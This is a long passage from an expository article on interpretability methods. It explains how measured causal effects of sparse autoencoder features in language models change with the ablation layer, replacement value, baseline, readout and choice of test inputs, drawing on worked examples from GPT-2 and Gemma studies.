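# How measured causal effects of language model features depend on the ablation layer and the number of test inputs

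## What does an ablation-based causal metric measure?

An ablation-based causal metric measures how much a language model's output changes when a researcher removes, or ablates, one internal component while the model is running. This change is called the ablation effect. In current research on the internals of language models, the component is often a feature, which is one of thousands of units that a separate network has learned to pick out of the model's internal state. Ideally, a feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic, a grammatical role or a first name. If removing a feature changes the output, the feature was contributing to that output, at least on that piece of text. Observing when a feature is active does not show this, because a feature can accompany a behaviour without contributing to it.

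### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how they work in terms that suit ablation well. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then computes an update from the vectors at every position in the text and adds it to them. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns each vector into logits, one raw score per token in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts the logits into probabilities.

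The running vector is called the residual stream. It equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one position's stream to another's, and a feedforward part, which works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use because it takes little compute to run, has 12 layers and a stream of 768 numbers per token.

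The residual stream is a running sum, so a researcher can remove something from it by subtraction. If they subtract it at a middle layer, it is missing for every later layer, and the final output includes any resulting changes in what those layers add.

### Features and their removal

The individual numbers in an activation, meaning the residual-stream vector at one layer and one position, have no obvious meaning. A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. To pull the concepts apart, researchers train a dictionary, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on many activations from one layer. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the usual form, which for an activation h reads:

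a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant and applies a function σ that typically turns negative values into zeros. What comes out, a, lists how active each feature is. Training pushes most of these activations to zero on any given input. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, each in proportion to its activation, plus a constant b. The sum ĥ is the reconstruction. It never matches h perfectly, and the remainder e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error. So the original activation is exactly

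h = b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + … + a_m d_m + e

where d_1 to d_m are the directions of the m features. Zero ablation of feature f at layer l and position t deletes one term from this sum:

h′ = h − a_f d_f

Here h and a_f are the values at that layer and position for the input in question, and the model carries on from h′. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, use this subtraction, summing over several features when they remove a set. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes a more roundabout procedure: encode the activation, set the chosen features to zero, decode, and add the original reconstruction error back. The result is the same vector, since every other term cancels. (Leaving out the error would be a different experiment.)

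Ablation can also replace a feature's activation with a value other than zero. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) write mean ablation as an edit of (r_f − a_f) d_f, where r_f is a fixed reference such as the feature's average activation.

Under this formula, the size of the edit depends on the input. Zero-ablating a feature with activation 40 subtracts 40 times the feature's direction. If the feature is inactive, ablating it subtracts nothing, so the measured effect is exactly zero, whatever effect the feature would have had if active. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) leaves inactive features out of its effect values and reports their number separately. Including the zeros would have lowered the averages from the same runs.

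### Three ways to read the effect

To get a number, the researcher runs the model twice on the same input, with and without the ablation, and compares some readout. The simplest readout is the logit z of one target token. More often researchers use a logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one:

LD = z(right) − z(wrong)

effect = LD with ablation − LD without

A logit difference is convenient because it is unaffected by adding the same amount to every logit, which also leaves the probabilities unchanged. The "wrong" side of the difference can be defined in several ways. For example, in a spelling task where the model has to name a word's first letter, Chanin and colleagues subtract the mean logit of the 25 incorrect letters. Under the sign convention above, a negative effect means that the ablation lowered the right answer's logit relative to the wrong side.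 Many papers report this drop as a positive number instead.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens. With p the probabilities before the ablation and p′ those after it,

KL(p‖p′) = Σ_v p(v) log [p(v) / p′(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. KL is zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise. The usual unit is the nat. For a sense of scale, suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and an ablation moves the split to 72–28: the KL divergence is then about 0.11 nats. The measure registers any change, including changes that have nothing to do with the task, and has no sign, so it cannot show whether the right answer gained or lost.

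Accuracy, finally, is the share of inputs on which the model gives the right answer, and the effect is the change in that share:

effect = (correct with ablation − correct without) / n

for n inputs. It is easy to understand and quite coarse. An ablation can erode a large margin without turning a single answer.

These readouts can differ widely for the same ablation. Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. On 800 statements, 90 answers flipped, or 11%. Accuracy fell by less, from 40.3% to 33.0%, because some flips corrected wrong answers. The published rates imply roughly 16 such flips, against 74 that made right answers wrong. Of the 90 flips, 86 went from true to false, which neither the flip rate nor the accuracy shows. The mean KL divergence,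 on 600 statements, was 0.11 nats. A reader who compared the 11% flip rate with another paper's seven-point loss of accuracy would mistake a difference in readout for a difference in features.

The choice of readout also affects how large the difference between two ablations appears. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares removing semantically meaningful features with removing control features of similar size that are active on the same prompt. The contrast is much larger in KL than in the absolute change in one logit. Median KL ranges from 0.02 to 0.38 for the chosen features and from 0.0001 to 0.005 for the controls. This is partly because KL has a slope of zero where nothing has changed, as *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* points out, so for small edits it grows roughly with the square of the change. Halving a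 small logit shift cuts the KL to about a quarter.

### From single effects to a reported number

An effect on one prompt says little about a feature in general, so researchers average over a probe set, the collection of inputs on which they run the ablation:

estimate = [effect(x_1) + effect(x_2) + … + effect(x_n)] / n

The metric also depends on whether we average the signed effects or their absolute values. If an ablation raises the logit difference by 1 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another, the average effect is 0, while the average absolute effect is 1. Papers use similar names for these two quantities.

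The average over a probe set is an estimate, and an estimate is always of something. Statisticians call the thing aimed at the estimand. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines it as the precise quantity that a method targets, and notes that a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) targets whether a concept can be decoded, which is a different quantity from the change in output after somebody disturbs that concept. For an ablation the estimand is an expectation:

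target = E[effect(x)], with x drawn from a distribution D, at a stated layer

D might be ordinary web text, questions about geography, or sentences of one fixed template. The estimate varies with which inputs are drawn from D, and varies less as n grows. The target does not depend on n, but changing D, the layer or any other part of the set-up gives a different target.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, bases a statistical procedure on this separation. Every reported score is an expectation over a declared distribution of inputs and a declared distribution of interventions. In one example, internal variables are swapped between two runs of a network, each with some probability. Swapping with probability 0.1 tests an explanation of the network under mild disturbance, while swapping with probability 0.5 tests it under severe disturbance, so the two tests support different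 claims even though they use the same code and score.

Guo and colleagues define every estimand within a narrow group of prompts that share a task, an answer and a length in tokens. Pooling the groups would mix what happens within a group with differences between groups. For their linear probes, differences between groups made up most of the pooled coefficient in the median case.

### The name features in GPT-2

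A small published experiment shows how much the choice of inputs can change a measured effect. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a standard task. The prompts look like "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", and the correct continuation is the name that occurs only once, here Mary. Munigety used 16 names, 7 places and 7 objects. The output measured is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Without ablation, this difference averages about 3.7, and the correct name has the higher logit on every prompt.

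Munigety trained a dictionary of 1,024 features on 2,000 such prompts, using layer 9 activations at the last token. About 87 features are active on a typical prompt. Each of the 16 names has at least one answer feature, such as "Mary is the answer", that is strongly active (30 to 52 on average) when that name is the right answer and weakly active (0 to 7) when it is the repeated one.

Munigety then ablated the ten most selective features one at a time. The logit difference fell by an average of 0.67 on prompts where the feature's own name was the answer. It barely changed on other prompts, as expected, because the features are mostly inactive there.

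What, then, is the effect of ablating one of these features? On prompts with its own name as the answer, about 0.67. On the rest, about 0. On a mixture, the average is 0.67 multiplied by the share of own-name prompts. With invented shares, and treating the effect on other prompts as exactly zero, the same feature in the same model gets these scores:

| Share of prompts with the feature's name as the answer (invented) | Average drop in logit difference |
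|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.34 |
| 1 in 16 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.007 |

A reader would consider this feature important given only the top row, but would probably discard it given only the bottom row. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would only make each estimate more precise.

The mix of prompts can reverse a ranking. On own-name prompts, Munigety found a drop of 1.16 for the Jane feature and 0.30 for the Eve feature, so Jane's is nearly four times as strong. In a hypothetical probe set where Jane is the answer on 10% of prompts and Eve on 50%, Jane's feature would average 0.12 and Eve's 0.15, so Eve's would rank higher.

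Munigety's own results include a mixed average of this kind. Ablating the single most selective feature across the whole test set lowered the mean logit difference from 3.71 to 3.60, a drop of 0.11. If the 16 names appeared equally often and the ablation affected only prompts with the feature's own name, a drop of 0.67 on those prompts would lower the overall mean by 0.04, and even Jane's drop of 1.16 would lower it by only 0.07. Either that feature's name was over-represented in the test set or the logit difference also fell slightly on other prompts. Accuracy was a coarser measure in the same test. It was 98.4% after one ablation and still 98.4% after fifteen simultaneous ablations, although the mean logit difference had fallen further, to 3.33.

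Even among own-name prompts, the average depends on the wording. In a later experiment in the same paper, the average drop was 0.89 on the original sentences, 0.79 with unfamiliar places and objects, and 0.42 after Munigety reworded the sentence to something like "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a book to". The features remained strongly active on the reworded sentences (27 to 44, against 28 to 52 before), so most of the decrease in the average must have come from how the rest of the model responded.

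The feature for Sid has a drop of 0.34 in one of the paper's experiments and 0.85 in another, though both use prompts of the original type with Sid as the answer. The drops for Mary's feature are 0.97 and 0.92. Mary's feature therefore appears almost three times as important as Sid's in the first experiment but about as important in the second, and Munigety does not comment on the discrepancy. The particular values should not be carried over to other models, because they come from one small model, one template, and a dictionary that Munigety describes as below the usual size and training budget, but the arithmetic of mixing prompts applies to any model.

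### What people use the number for

Researchers commonly use ablation effects to rank the thousands of features in a dictionary and find the few that matter for some behaviour. Ranking by activity alone can mislead. Guo and colleagues give the example of Gemma-2-9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak", where the probability of "Turkish" is 0.349. Ablating the feature that a statistical selection method had ranked first hardly changed that probability, although the edit was four times as large as the one for the feature ranked 23rd. Ablating the 23rd feature raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. The researchers chose this single prompt after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the point but does not prove it.

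In Munigety's data, too, features that responded more exclusively to their name as the answer tended to have smaller ablation effects (a correlation of −0.56). But with ten features, this correlation is not quite significant by the usual standard, and Sid, one of the features driving it, is the feature whose effect more than doubled in the other experiment.

Researchers also use ablation to compare whole dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues measured how often a feature for "starts with S" fails to fire on a word like "short" because a more specific feature fires in its place. They count a case only if the specific feature has the largest ablation effect of any feature and exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0 logits, a fixed cut-off chosen by inspecting the data. They applied this rule to hundreds of dictionaries. Anything that shrinks all ablation effects without changing the dictionary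 will therefore lower the count and make the dictionary look better.

The most ambitious claim that ablation metrics are used to support is that a model relies on a concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* gives strong evidence for this on one of its tasks. Removing nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar frequency and strength of activation left it at 93.6% on average. The matched control is important because without it, the drop might only show that removing any nine active features breaks the model. With another type of dictionary and another task, removing five selected features left accuracy at 95.7%, against 98.3% for the controls. Both results count as evidence of a causal role, but the difference from the controls was 75.2 percentage points in the first and 2.6 in the second.

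Any such figure depends on at least five choices: the layer, what replaces the feature, the token positions where it is replaced, the inputs, and the readout. Guo and colleagues ablate at every position except the first, whereas Munigety ablates only at the last. Munigety zeroes one feature at the last token of the layer 9 residual stream, on prompts that share one template and have that feature's name as the answer. The resulting figure, 0.67, is the average fall in the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. "Layer 9" is still ambiguous, since it could mean the stream before or after that layer has added its output. This could affect the result because two of the attention heads that do most to bring the right name to the last token are in layer 9.

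## What exactly is removed when a reconstruction is ablated?

Researchers use "ablating the feature" for two different procedures. One subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation and leaves the rest unchanged, including the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation the dictionary misses. The other replaces the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction without the feature, so it removes the reconstruction error too.

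### Keeping the error or dropping it

Write v = a_f d_f for the feature's contribution. The error-preserving procedure is the ordinary subtraction, h − v. Since h = ĥ + e, the reconstruction-only procedure passes this vector to the later layers instead:

ĥ − v = h − e − v

So the second procedure removes v and e together. Let F stand for the readout as a function of the activation at the ablation layer. If a researcher compares the reconstruction-only run with the ordinary, clean run, the result splits into two parts:

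F(ĥ − v) − F(h) = [F(ĥ) − F(h)] + [F(ĥ − v) − F(ĥ)]

The first bracket is the effect of replacing the activation with its reconstruction, which is the same for every feature in the dictionary. The second bracket is the effect of removing feature f. Measuring that effect alone requires a baseline run on the intact reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses this baseline for its main measurement of feature effects, although another procedure in the paper adds the error back. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) uses the error-preserving subtraction, for which the clean run is the right baseline.

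An invented example shows the effect the wrong baseline can have. Suppose the readout is the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over some text, so higher is worse. A researcher ablates one feature at layer A and a similar one at layer B.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, clean run | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Loss, intact reconstruction | 3.20 | 3.05 |
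| Loss, reconstruction without the feature | 3.25 | 3.15 |
| Increase over the clean run | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Increase over the intact reconstruction | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The feature at layer A looks more important than the one at layer B when the baseline is the clean run, but it has only half the effect when the baseline is the intact reconstruction. The dictionary's error accounts for four fifths of A's 0.25 effect against the clean run, so training a better dictionary for layer A could shrink that figure without any change in the model.

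The mistake matters less within a single layer, because the first bracket adds the same amount to every feature's average loss and so does not change the ranking of features. The amount can differ between layers or dictionaries, so the mistake can distort those comparisons.

The split above does not hold for KL divergence, so subtracting the reconstruction's KL from the ablated reconstruction's KL does not correct for using the clean run as the baseline. Suppose the clean model divides its probability 50–50 between two tokens, the intact reconstruction changes this to 60–40, and removing the feature changes it back to 50–50. The KL from the clean run is 0.02 nats for the intact reconstruction and 0 for the ablated one, so subtraction gives the feature an effect of −0.02 nats. The KL between the two reconstruction runs is 0.02 nats. Only this last figure measures what removing the feature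 did, and the researcher has to compute it directly from those two runs.

Even with the right baseline for each, the two procedures can disagree, because they subtract the same vector v from different starting points, h and ĥ, and the later layers respond nonlinearly. For example, the error e may contain some of the same information as the feature. The error-preserving run leaves that information available to later layers, which may use it once the feature is removed. In the reconstruction-only runs it is missing from the start, so the feature may look more important. Error-preserving ablation measures the feature's effect in the model as it actually runs, whereas reconstruction-only ablation measures it in a modified model in which one layer passes on only what the dictionary can express. Studying that modified model is reasonable if the dictionary itself is the subject.

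### What the dictionary's error does to the output

Early evidence suggested that the error is more than harmless noise, so the first bracket is not close to zero and the choice of baseline matters. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities much more than moving the activation equally far in a random direction, and he called the errors pathological.

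Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison on about 2 million tokens of web text and found the same thing. But they argued that a random direction disturbs the model too little to be a fair comparison. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and little along others, and a random direction mostly misses the ones with high variation. They generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between two of these as the direction. Against this control, the reconstruction errors no longer looked abnormally damaging.

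At layer 6, reconstructions from dictionaries of several sparsities produced almost the same average KL as the control. The match varied considerably across other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not determine why. So reconstruction errors are about as disruptive as a realistic perturbation of the same length, at least at some layers of one small model. Every reconstruction-only run still includes this disruption.

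The length of the error also predicts its effect poorly. Lee and Heimersheim tested end-to-end dictionaries, which researchers train to preserve the model's output instead of the activation itself. These dictionaries have long error vectors but a low KL. When Lee and Heimersheim stretched the error vectors, the KL stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose sharply. (For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.) A reader therefore cannot work out the size of the first bracket from a dictionary's squared error.

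*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moves an activation step by step towards a target and records where the model's output changes fastest. This happens around step 41.1 for targets taken from real activations, 41.5 for reconstructions of those targets, and 52.5 for random targets. By this test, a reconstruction is nearly a normal activation, with a small systematic shift. This fits with Lee and Heimersheim's result. The later layers can process an activation much as they would a normal one and still produce a somewhat different prediction.

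Replacing an activation with its reconstruction can improve the model on one readout and appear harmful on another. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a dictionary whose reconstructions move probability towards the correct next token, so the loss is lower than in the clean run. Its KL from the clean run is nonetheless 495 in the paper's units, compared with 109 for TopK, a standard dictionary type. The paper attributes this to the dictionary discarding parts of the activation that do not help prediction. With such a dictionary, measuring a harmful ablation against the clean run would understate its effect on loss and probably overstate its effect on KL.

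It is less clear what the missing part contains. It may hold features the dictionary failed to learn. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) tested one version of this idea on GPT-2 small in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They took features that had a dictionary entry at one layer but no good counterpart at the next, looked for their directions in the next layer's reconstruction error, and found no sign of them. Some features therefore seem to be gone by the next layer, perhaps because they split or merged. The errors could still hold other features that no dictionary in the series had captured.

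The size of the error can also change steadily with depth. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that reconstructions became less faithful in deeper layers for every dictionary trained. When error grows this way, ablating features in each layer's reconstruction and comparing every result with the clean run could make effects appear to grow with depth, even if every feature had the same effect.

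### Features that span several layers

The dictionaries in that last study are crosscoders, and they add a further ambiguity. An ordinary dictionary covers one layer. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, a crosscoder encodes the activations of several layers together into one shared list of feature activations, then reconstructs each layer with a decoder of its own:

z = σ(W_enc,1 h_1 + … + W_enc,L h_L + b_enc)

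ĥ_l = W_dec,l z + b_l, for each layer l from 1 to L

Crosscoders are appealing because many features persist from layer to layer. Balcells and colleagues found a feature for the word "panic" in six successive dictionaries, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between consecutive versions of the feature. A crosscoder can represent all such versions as one feature f, with a single activation z_f and a separate direction d_f,l at each layer l.

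The instruction "ablate feature f" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layers. At layer l, the error-preserving edit is h_l − z_f d_f,l, and the researcher can make it at one layer, a few, or all of them. Ablating at one layer may remove almost all of the feature's effect or only a small share. *fmxcoders* (2026) defines norm coherence, which compares the lengths of a feature's directions across layers and runs from 1, when one layer has all the weight, to L, when all layers have equal weight. If the score is near 1, the obvious choice is the layer with most of the weight, but if it is near L, choosing any single layer is arbitrary.

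Ablating at every layer can subtract the same contribution more than once, because the residual stream carries each edit forward. Suppose a feature contributes 10 units along the same direction at layers 5 and 6, and the 10 units at layer 6 are just those carried forward from layer 5. Subtracting 10 at layer 5 leaves 0 at layer 6. If the researcher then subtracts the 10 recorded at layer 6 before the edits, the stream has −10 units, a value that the feature may never take in normal use. To avoid this, the researcher would have to subtract only what is left at each layer or scale the edits down, and either choice would affect the result.

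The activation z_f depends on all L layers, so the researcher must run the whole model once to compute it before editing an early layer. The amount removed at layer 5 therefore depends partly on the activations at layer 12, whereas with an ordinary dictionary it depends only on the layer being edited.

Two papers show different ways to specify an intervention. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* gives its ablation results separately for each of the model's four feedforward layers. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a crosscoder that spans three models instead of several layers. To find out what a preliminary training stage had changed in a model, the researchers encoded the activations from before and after it, decoded the difference between the two lists of feature activations, and added or subtracted the result at the output of block 14. Because they add or subtract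 only this decoded difference, the crosscoder's error never enters the edited activation. They report that the edit applies at every position except the first and that its size is 6.2% of the length of the residual-stream vector.

### What takes the feature's place

So far the removed feature has simply gone to zero. The general edit, (r − a_f) d_f, leaves open the reference value r, and the main options are:

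- Zero ablation sets r = 0.
- Mean ablation sets r to the feature's average activation over some reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets r to the feature's activation on another input, which the researcher either draws at random or picks because it has a different correct answer.
- Optimal ablation sets r to whichever constant does the least damage to the model's performance, averaged over the inputs.

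The effect of mean ablation on a usually inactive feature depends heavily on the reference set. For example, a hypothetical feature might have an activation of 40 on one input in 50 and 0 on the rest. Its average over all inputs is 0.8, so mean ablation removes 98% of it where it is active and raises its activation from 0 to 0.8 on the other 49 inputs. But if the researcher averages only over inputs where the feature is active, as in a probe set built around one name or topic, then r = 40 and the ablation changes nothing on those inputs. If a paper reports a mean ablation without its reference set, readers can't tell whether it removed nearly all of the feature or almost none.

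*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains why the choice of replacement value matters. Replacing a component's value can hurt the model in two ways. Deletion removes information about the input that the model would have used. Spoofing inserts wrong information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that did not occur in training. Someone who asks how much a component matters usually wants to measure the effect of deletion.

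Munigety's name features illustrate the second kind of spoofing. If Mary has only one answer feature, setting it to zero on a Mary prompt leaves no answer feature strongly active, a state that does not occur on the normal prompts. Part of the measured drop could come from how the later layers respond to this state.

Li and Janson's optimal ablation is meant to minimize spoofing. They argue that any method whose replacement doesn't depend on the input is, in effect, drawing from a set of constants. Its average damage is the average over those constants, which can't be lower than the damage done by the least harmful one. The best single constant therefore does no more damage than zero, mean or random resample ablation. Since all these methods delete the same information, Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of the best constant to spoofing.

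In GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task, the effect of optimal ablation for the median attention head or feedforward block was 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of resample ablation and 33.0% of that of mean ablation. On this account, most of the effect of zero-ablating a typical component comes from giving the model an unfamiliar value.

These percentages are for whole heads and blocks and should not be applied to features. Zero ablation is probably a milder edit for a sparse feature, whose most common value is zero, than for a head, whose output is almost never zero in normal use. Optimal ablation requires training a constant separately for each component and each set of inputs. The best constant can preserve whatever those inputs have in common, which helps answer some questions but interferes with others.

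### How earlier studies found that these choices change conclusions

Researchers had learned this lesson about larger components before dictionaries came into wide use. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) studied activation patching, which works in the opposite direction from ablation. The researcher corrupts the prompt so that the model no longer gives the correct answer, then restores one component's original value and measures how far this recovers the answer.

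They compared two ways of corrupting the prompt: adding strong random noise to the vectors for the key words, and swapping those words for similar ones, for example "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, they restored five neighbouring feedforward layers at a time on 145 pairs of prompts. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which earlier researchers had interpreted as the place where the model retrieves facts, but the peak was hardly noticeable with swapped words. Across different numbers of restored layers, the highest value with noise was two to five times that with swapped words.

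On indirect object identification, the two methods picked out different attention heads. When the readout was the probability of the right answer, word swapping detected one of the three heads known to copy the right name to the output, and noise detected none. Noise also made one early head appear to harm the model's performance, although earlier evidence showed that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states where its mechanisms break down, and they recommend word swapping. But they do not go as far as calling the noise results illusory, and for some arithmetic tasks in another model, word swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did.

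*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that supposedly carry out a task. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the logit difference remains. The researchers who discovered the circuit for indirect object identification had reported that 87% remained.

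Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other defensible methods. They replaced mean ablation with resample ablation, ablated connections between components instead of whole components, and ablated at all positions instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. The score also rose with the number of prompts they averaged to get the replacement value for mean ablation.

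The result also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 1.75 / 2.05, or about 85%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of gap in real data, where a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

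Another of their examples shows spoofing. A model has to say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model removed the original information, and the model was right about a third of the time, the same as random guessing. Resample ablation with an athlete from a different sport also removed that information, but the model was right 0% of the time because the replacement activations carried a specific wrong answer.

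Miller and colleagues' most instructive case is a tiny transformer that a compiler built from a known program, so they did not have to reverse-engineer it. It computes what fraction of the characters so far are an "x". One of its connections transmits only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the program, so by that test the connection belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, which changes nothing and leaves the connection out of the circuit. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the truth and used it to judge three search algorithms that worked by resampling, or an approximation of it. All three fell short by that standard, but they scored perfectly when Miller and colleagues compared them with the resample circuit.

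Zhang and Nanda recommend one method over the other, while Miller and colleagues say that for many of these choices no method is correct in general, because the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests for everything a component supplies, including what never varies, while mean or resample ablation tests only for what varies across the chosen inputs. The compiled transformer strongly supports Miller and colleagues' view, because the right circuit depended on the question even though the program was fully known. Under either view, it is sensible to avoid ablating with values that never occur when the model runs normally.

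### The size of the edit

Two zero ablations at the same layer, with the same baseline, can differ greatly in size. We can measure this size by the perturbation norm, ‖a_f d_f‖, which is the length of the vector that the ablation removes. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Noël found that the median perturbation norm ranges from 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features to 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. Comparing rare features with frequent ones therefore also means comparing small edits with large ones.

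Noël shows that this can reverse a result. He compared the effect on the output of a trained dictionary's rarest features with that of features of matching frequency from an untrained, random dictionary. In raw KL, the trained features had less effect, with a typical ratio of trained to random of 0.683 (95% confidence interval 0.459 to 0.961). After he divided each KL by the perturbation norm, the ratio was 1.687 (1.171 to 2.498). Both results are statistically significant and come from the same features and runs. The two ratios imply that the trained features' edits were typically around 40% as long as the random features' edits. Noël also audited five well-known papers that ablate single features, and in four of them he found no statement on whether the effects were normalised this way.

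Dividing by the norm assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the edit. This is about right for small changes in a logit difference, but KL grows roughly with the square of a small edit. Suppose two features would have the same effect at equal size, but one edit has a norm of 3.60 and the other 14.76, a ratio of 4.1. The larger edit then has a KL about 17 times as large. Dividing by the norm still leaves a factor of 4.1, and making the two equal would require dividing by the squared norm. This is reassuring for Noël's comparison, because a stronger correction would raise the trained features' ratio further above 1.

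Larger edits do not follow the square law either. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations progressively further along a direction, the KL typically stayed nearly flat at first and then rose roughly linearly. On such a curve, a short edit has a lower effect per unit of length than a long one along the same direction, so the normalised effect is still not a fixed property of the feature. For very short edits, dividing by a length close to zero also magnifies any measurement noise.

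An alternative is to leave the effect in its original units and compare it with a control of the same size. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does this for sets of features. It adds other features in random order until the length of their combined contribution to the residual stream matches that of the tested features within a set tolerance. Matching the number of features would not be enough, because their activations differ and their directions can partly cancel. This approach needs no assumption about how effects grow with size, but the sizes must match closely. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, the shuffled control is 4.5% of the residual stream's length and the real edit is 6.2%, so the real edit is more than a third larger and could have a larger effect for that reason alone.

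A control of equal length can still be unfair. Lee and Heimersheim added the directions of inactive dictionary features to activations. Directions from every dictionary had more effect than purely random directions of the same length. Compared with more realistic random directions, some dictionaries' directions had more effect and others had less. A researcher who used only the purely random directions as a control would conclude that every dictionary had found directions of special importance to the model.

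Whether to normalise depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose ablating a feature with a norm of 15 lowers the logit difference by 0.45, while ablating another with a norm of 4 lowers it by 0.20. The first has the larger raw effect, but the second has the larger effect per unit of norm, 0.05 against 0.03. The raw effect is the right quantity for comparing how much each feature contributes to the model's answer on these inputs, because being strongly active is part of how the first feature contributes. Normalising would instead compare the features as if they were equally active. The normalised effect is better for comparing how sensitive the output is to each direction. This was closer to Noël's purpose, since he wanted to know whether training had found better directions than chance.

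When comparing layers, researchers can also state the size of the edit relative to the residual stream, as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* does. If the residual-stream vector has a length of 100 at one layer and 400 at another, removing 10 units takes away 10% at the first and 2.5% at the second. Giving the raw effect together with the lengths of the edit and the stream is better still, because readers can then calculate whichever version they need.

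### The first token

Many models put a special marker at the start of every text, and its activation is unlike those at other positions. Noël used cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, to compare activations with their reconstructions from a dictionary that Google released for Gemma-2-2B. The similarity was about 0.93 at ordinary positions and 0.44 at the first. The first activation vector is also so long that it dominates any statistic that pools all positions.

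The standard measure of a dictionary's quality is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (total squared error) / (total squared distance of the activations from their mean)

The fraction of variance explained by the released dictionary was 0.863 without the first position and −3.5 with it. The −3.5 means the squared error is 4.5 times the variance, so using the average activation everywhere would have given a far better reconstruction. Both figures describe the same dictionary, but a reader who saw only the second would think it useless.

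The first token affects the two ablation procedures differently. Error-preserving ablation leaves the dictionary's error in place, so the poor reconstruction never reaches the later layers. Reconstruction-only ablation at every position replaces the first token's activation with a quite different one, which can affect later positions through attention. The intact-reconstruction baseline includes the same damage, so the comparison is still formally valid, but the model is not working normally in either run. Guo and colleagues and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* avoid the problem by not editing the first position.

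A researcher who computes a mean activation for mean ablation, or an average perturbation norm for scaling, has to exclude the marker from those averages as well as from the edits. If a feature is very active on the marker, that single position per text can raise the feature's mean well above any value it has on ordinary words.

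## Why does the ablation layer change the result?

Once a layer has written a feature's contribution into the residual stream, the contribution can stay there for many layers, and a researcher can subtract it at any of them. Even identical subtractions can have different effects at different layers. The choice of layer determines which components have already used the feature and which can still react to its absence. (The dictionary's reconstruction error can also differ between layers, but error-preserving ablation keeps it out of the measurement.)

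### Direct and total effects

The residual stream is a sum, so removing a vector from it can change the model's output even if the outputs of all later components stay fixed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, call this change the direct effect. Researchers isolate it by changing one component and holding all the others at their clean-run values. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which also includes the changes in later components' outputs.

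Suppose a researcher removes a feature's contribution v = a_f d_f at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Let u be the direction along which the unembedding step reads off the logit difference, and let s be the number by which the model divides the stream just before that step. If we count drops in the logit difference as positive, and treat s as fixed for now,

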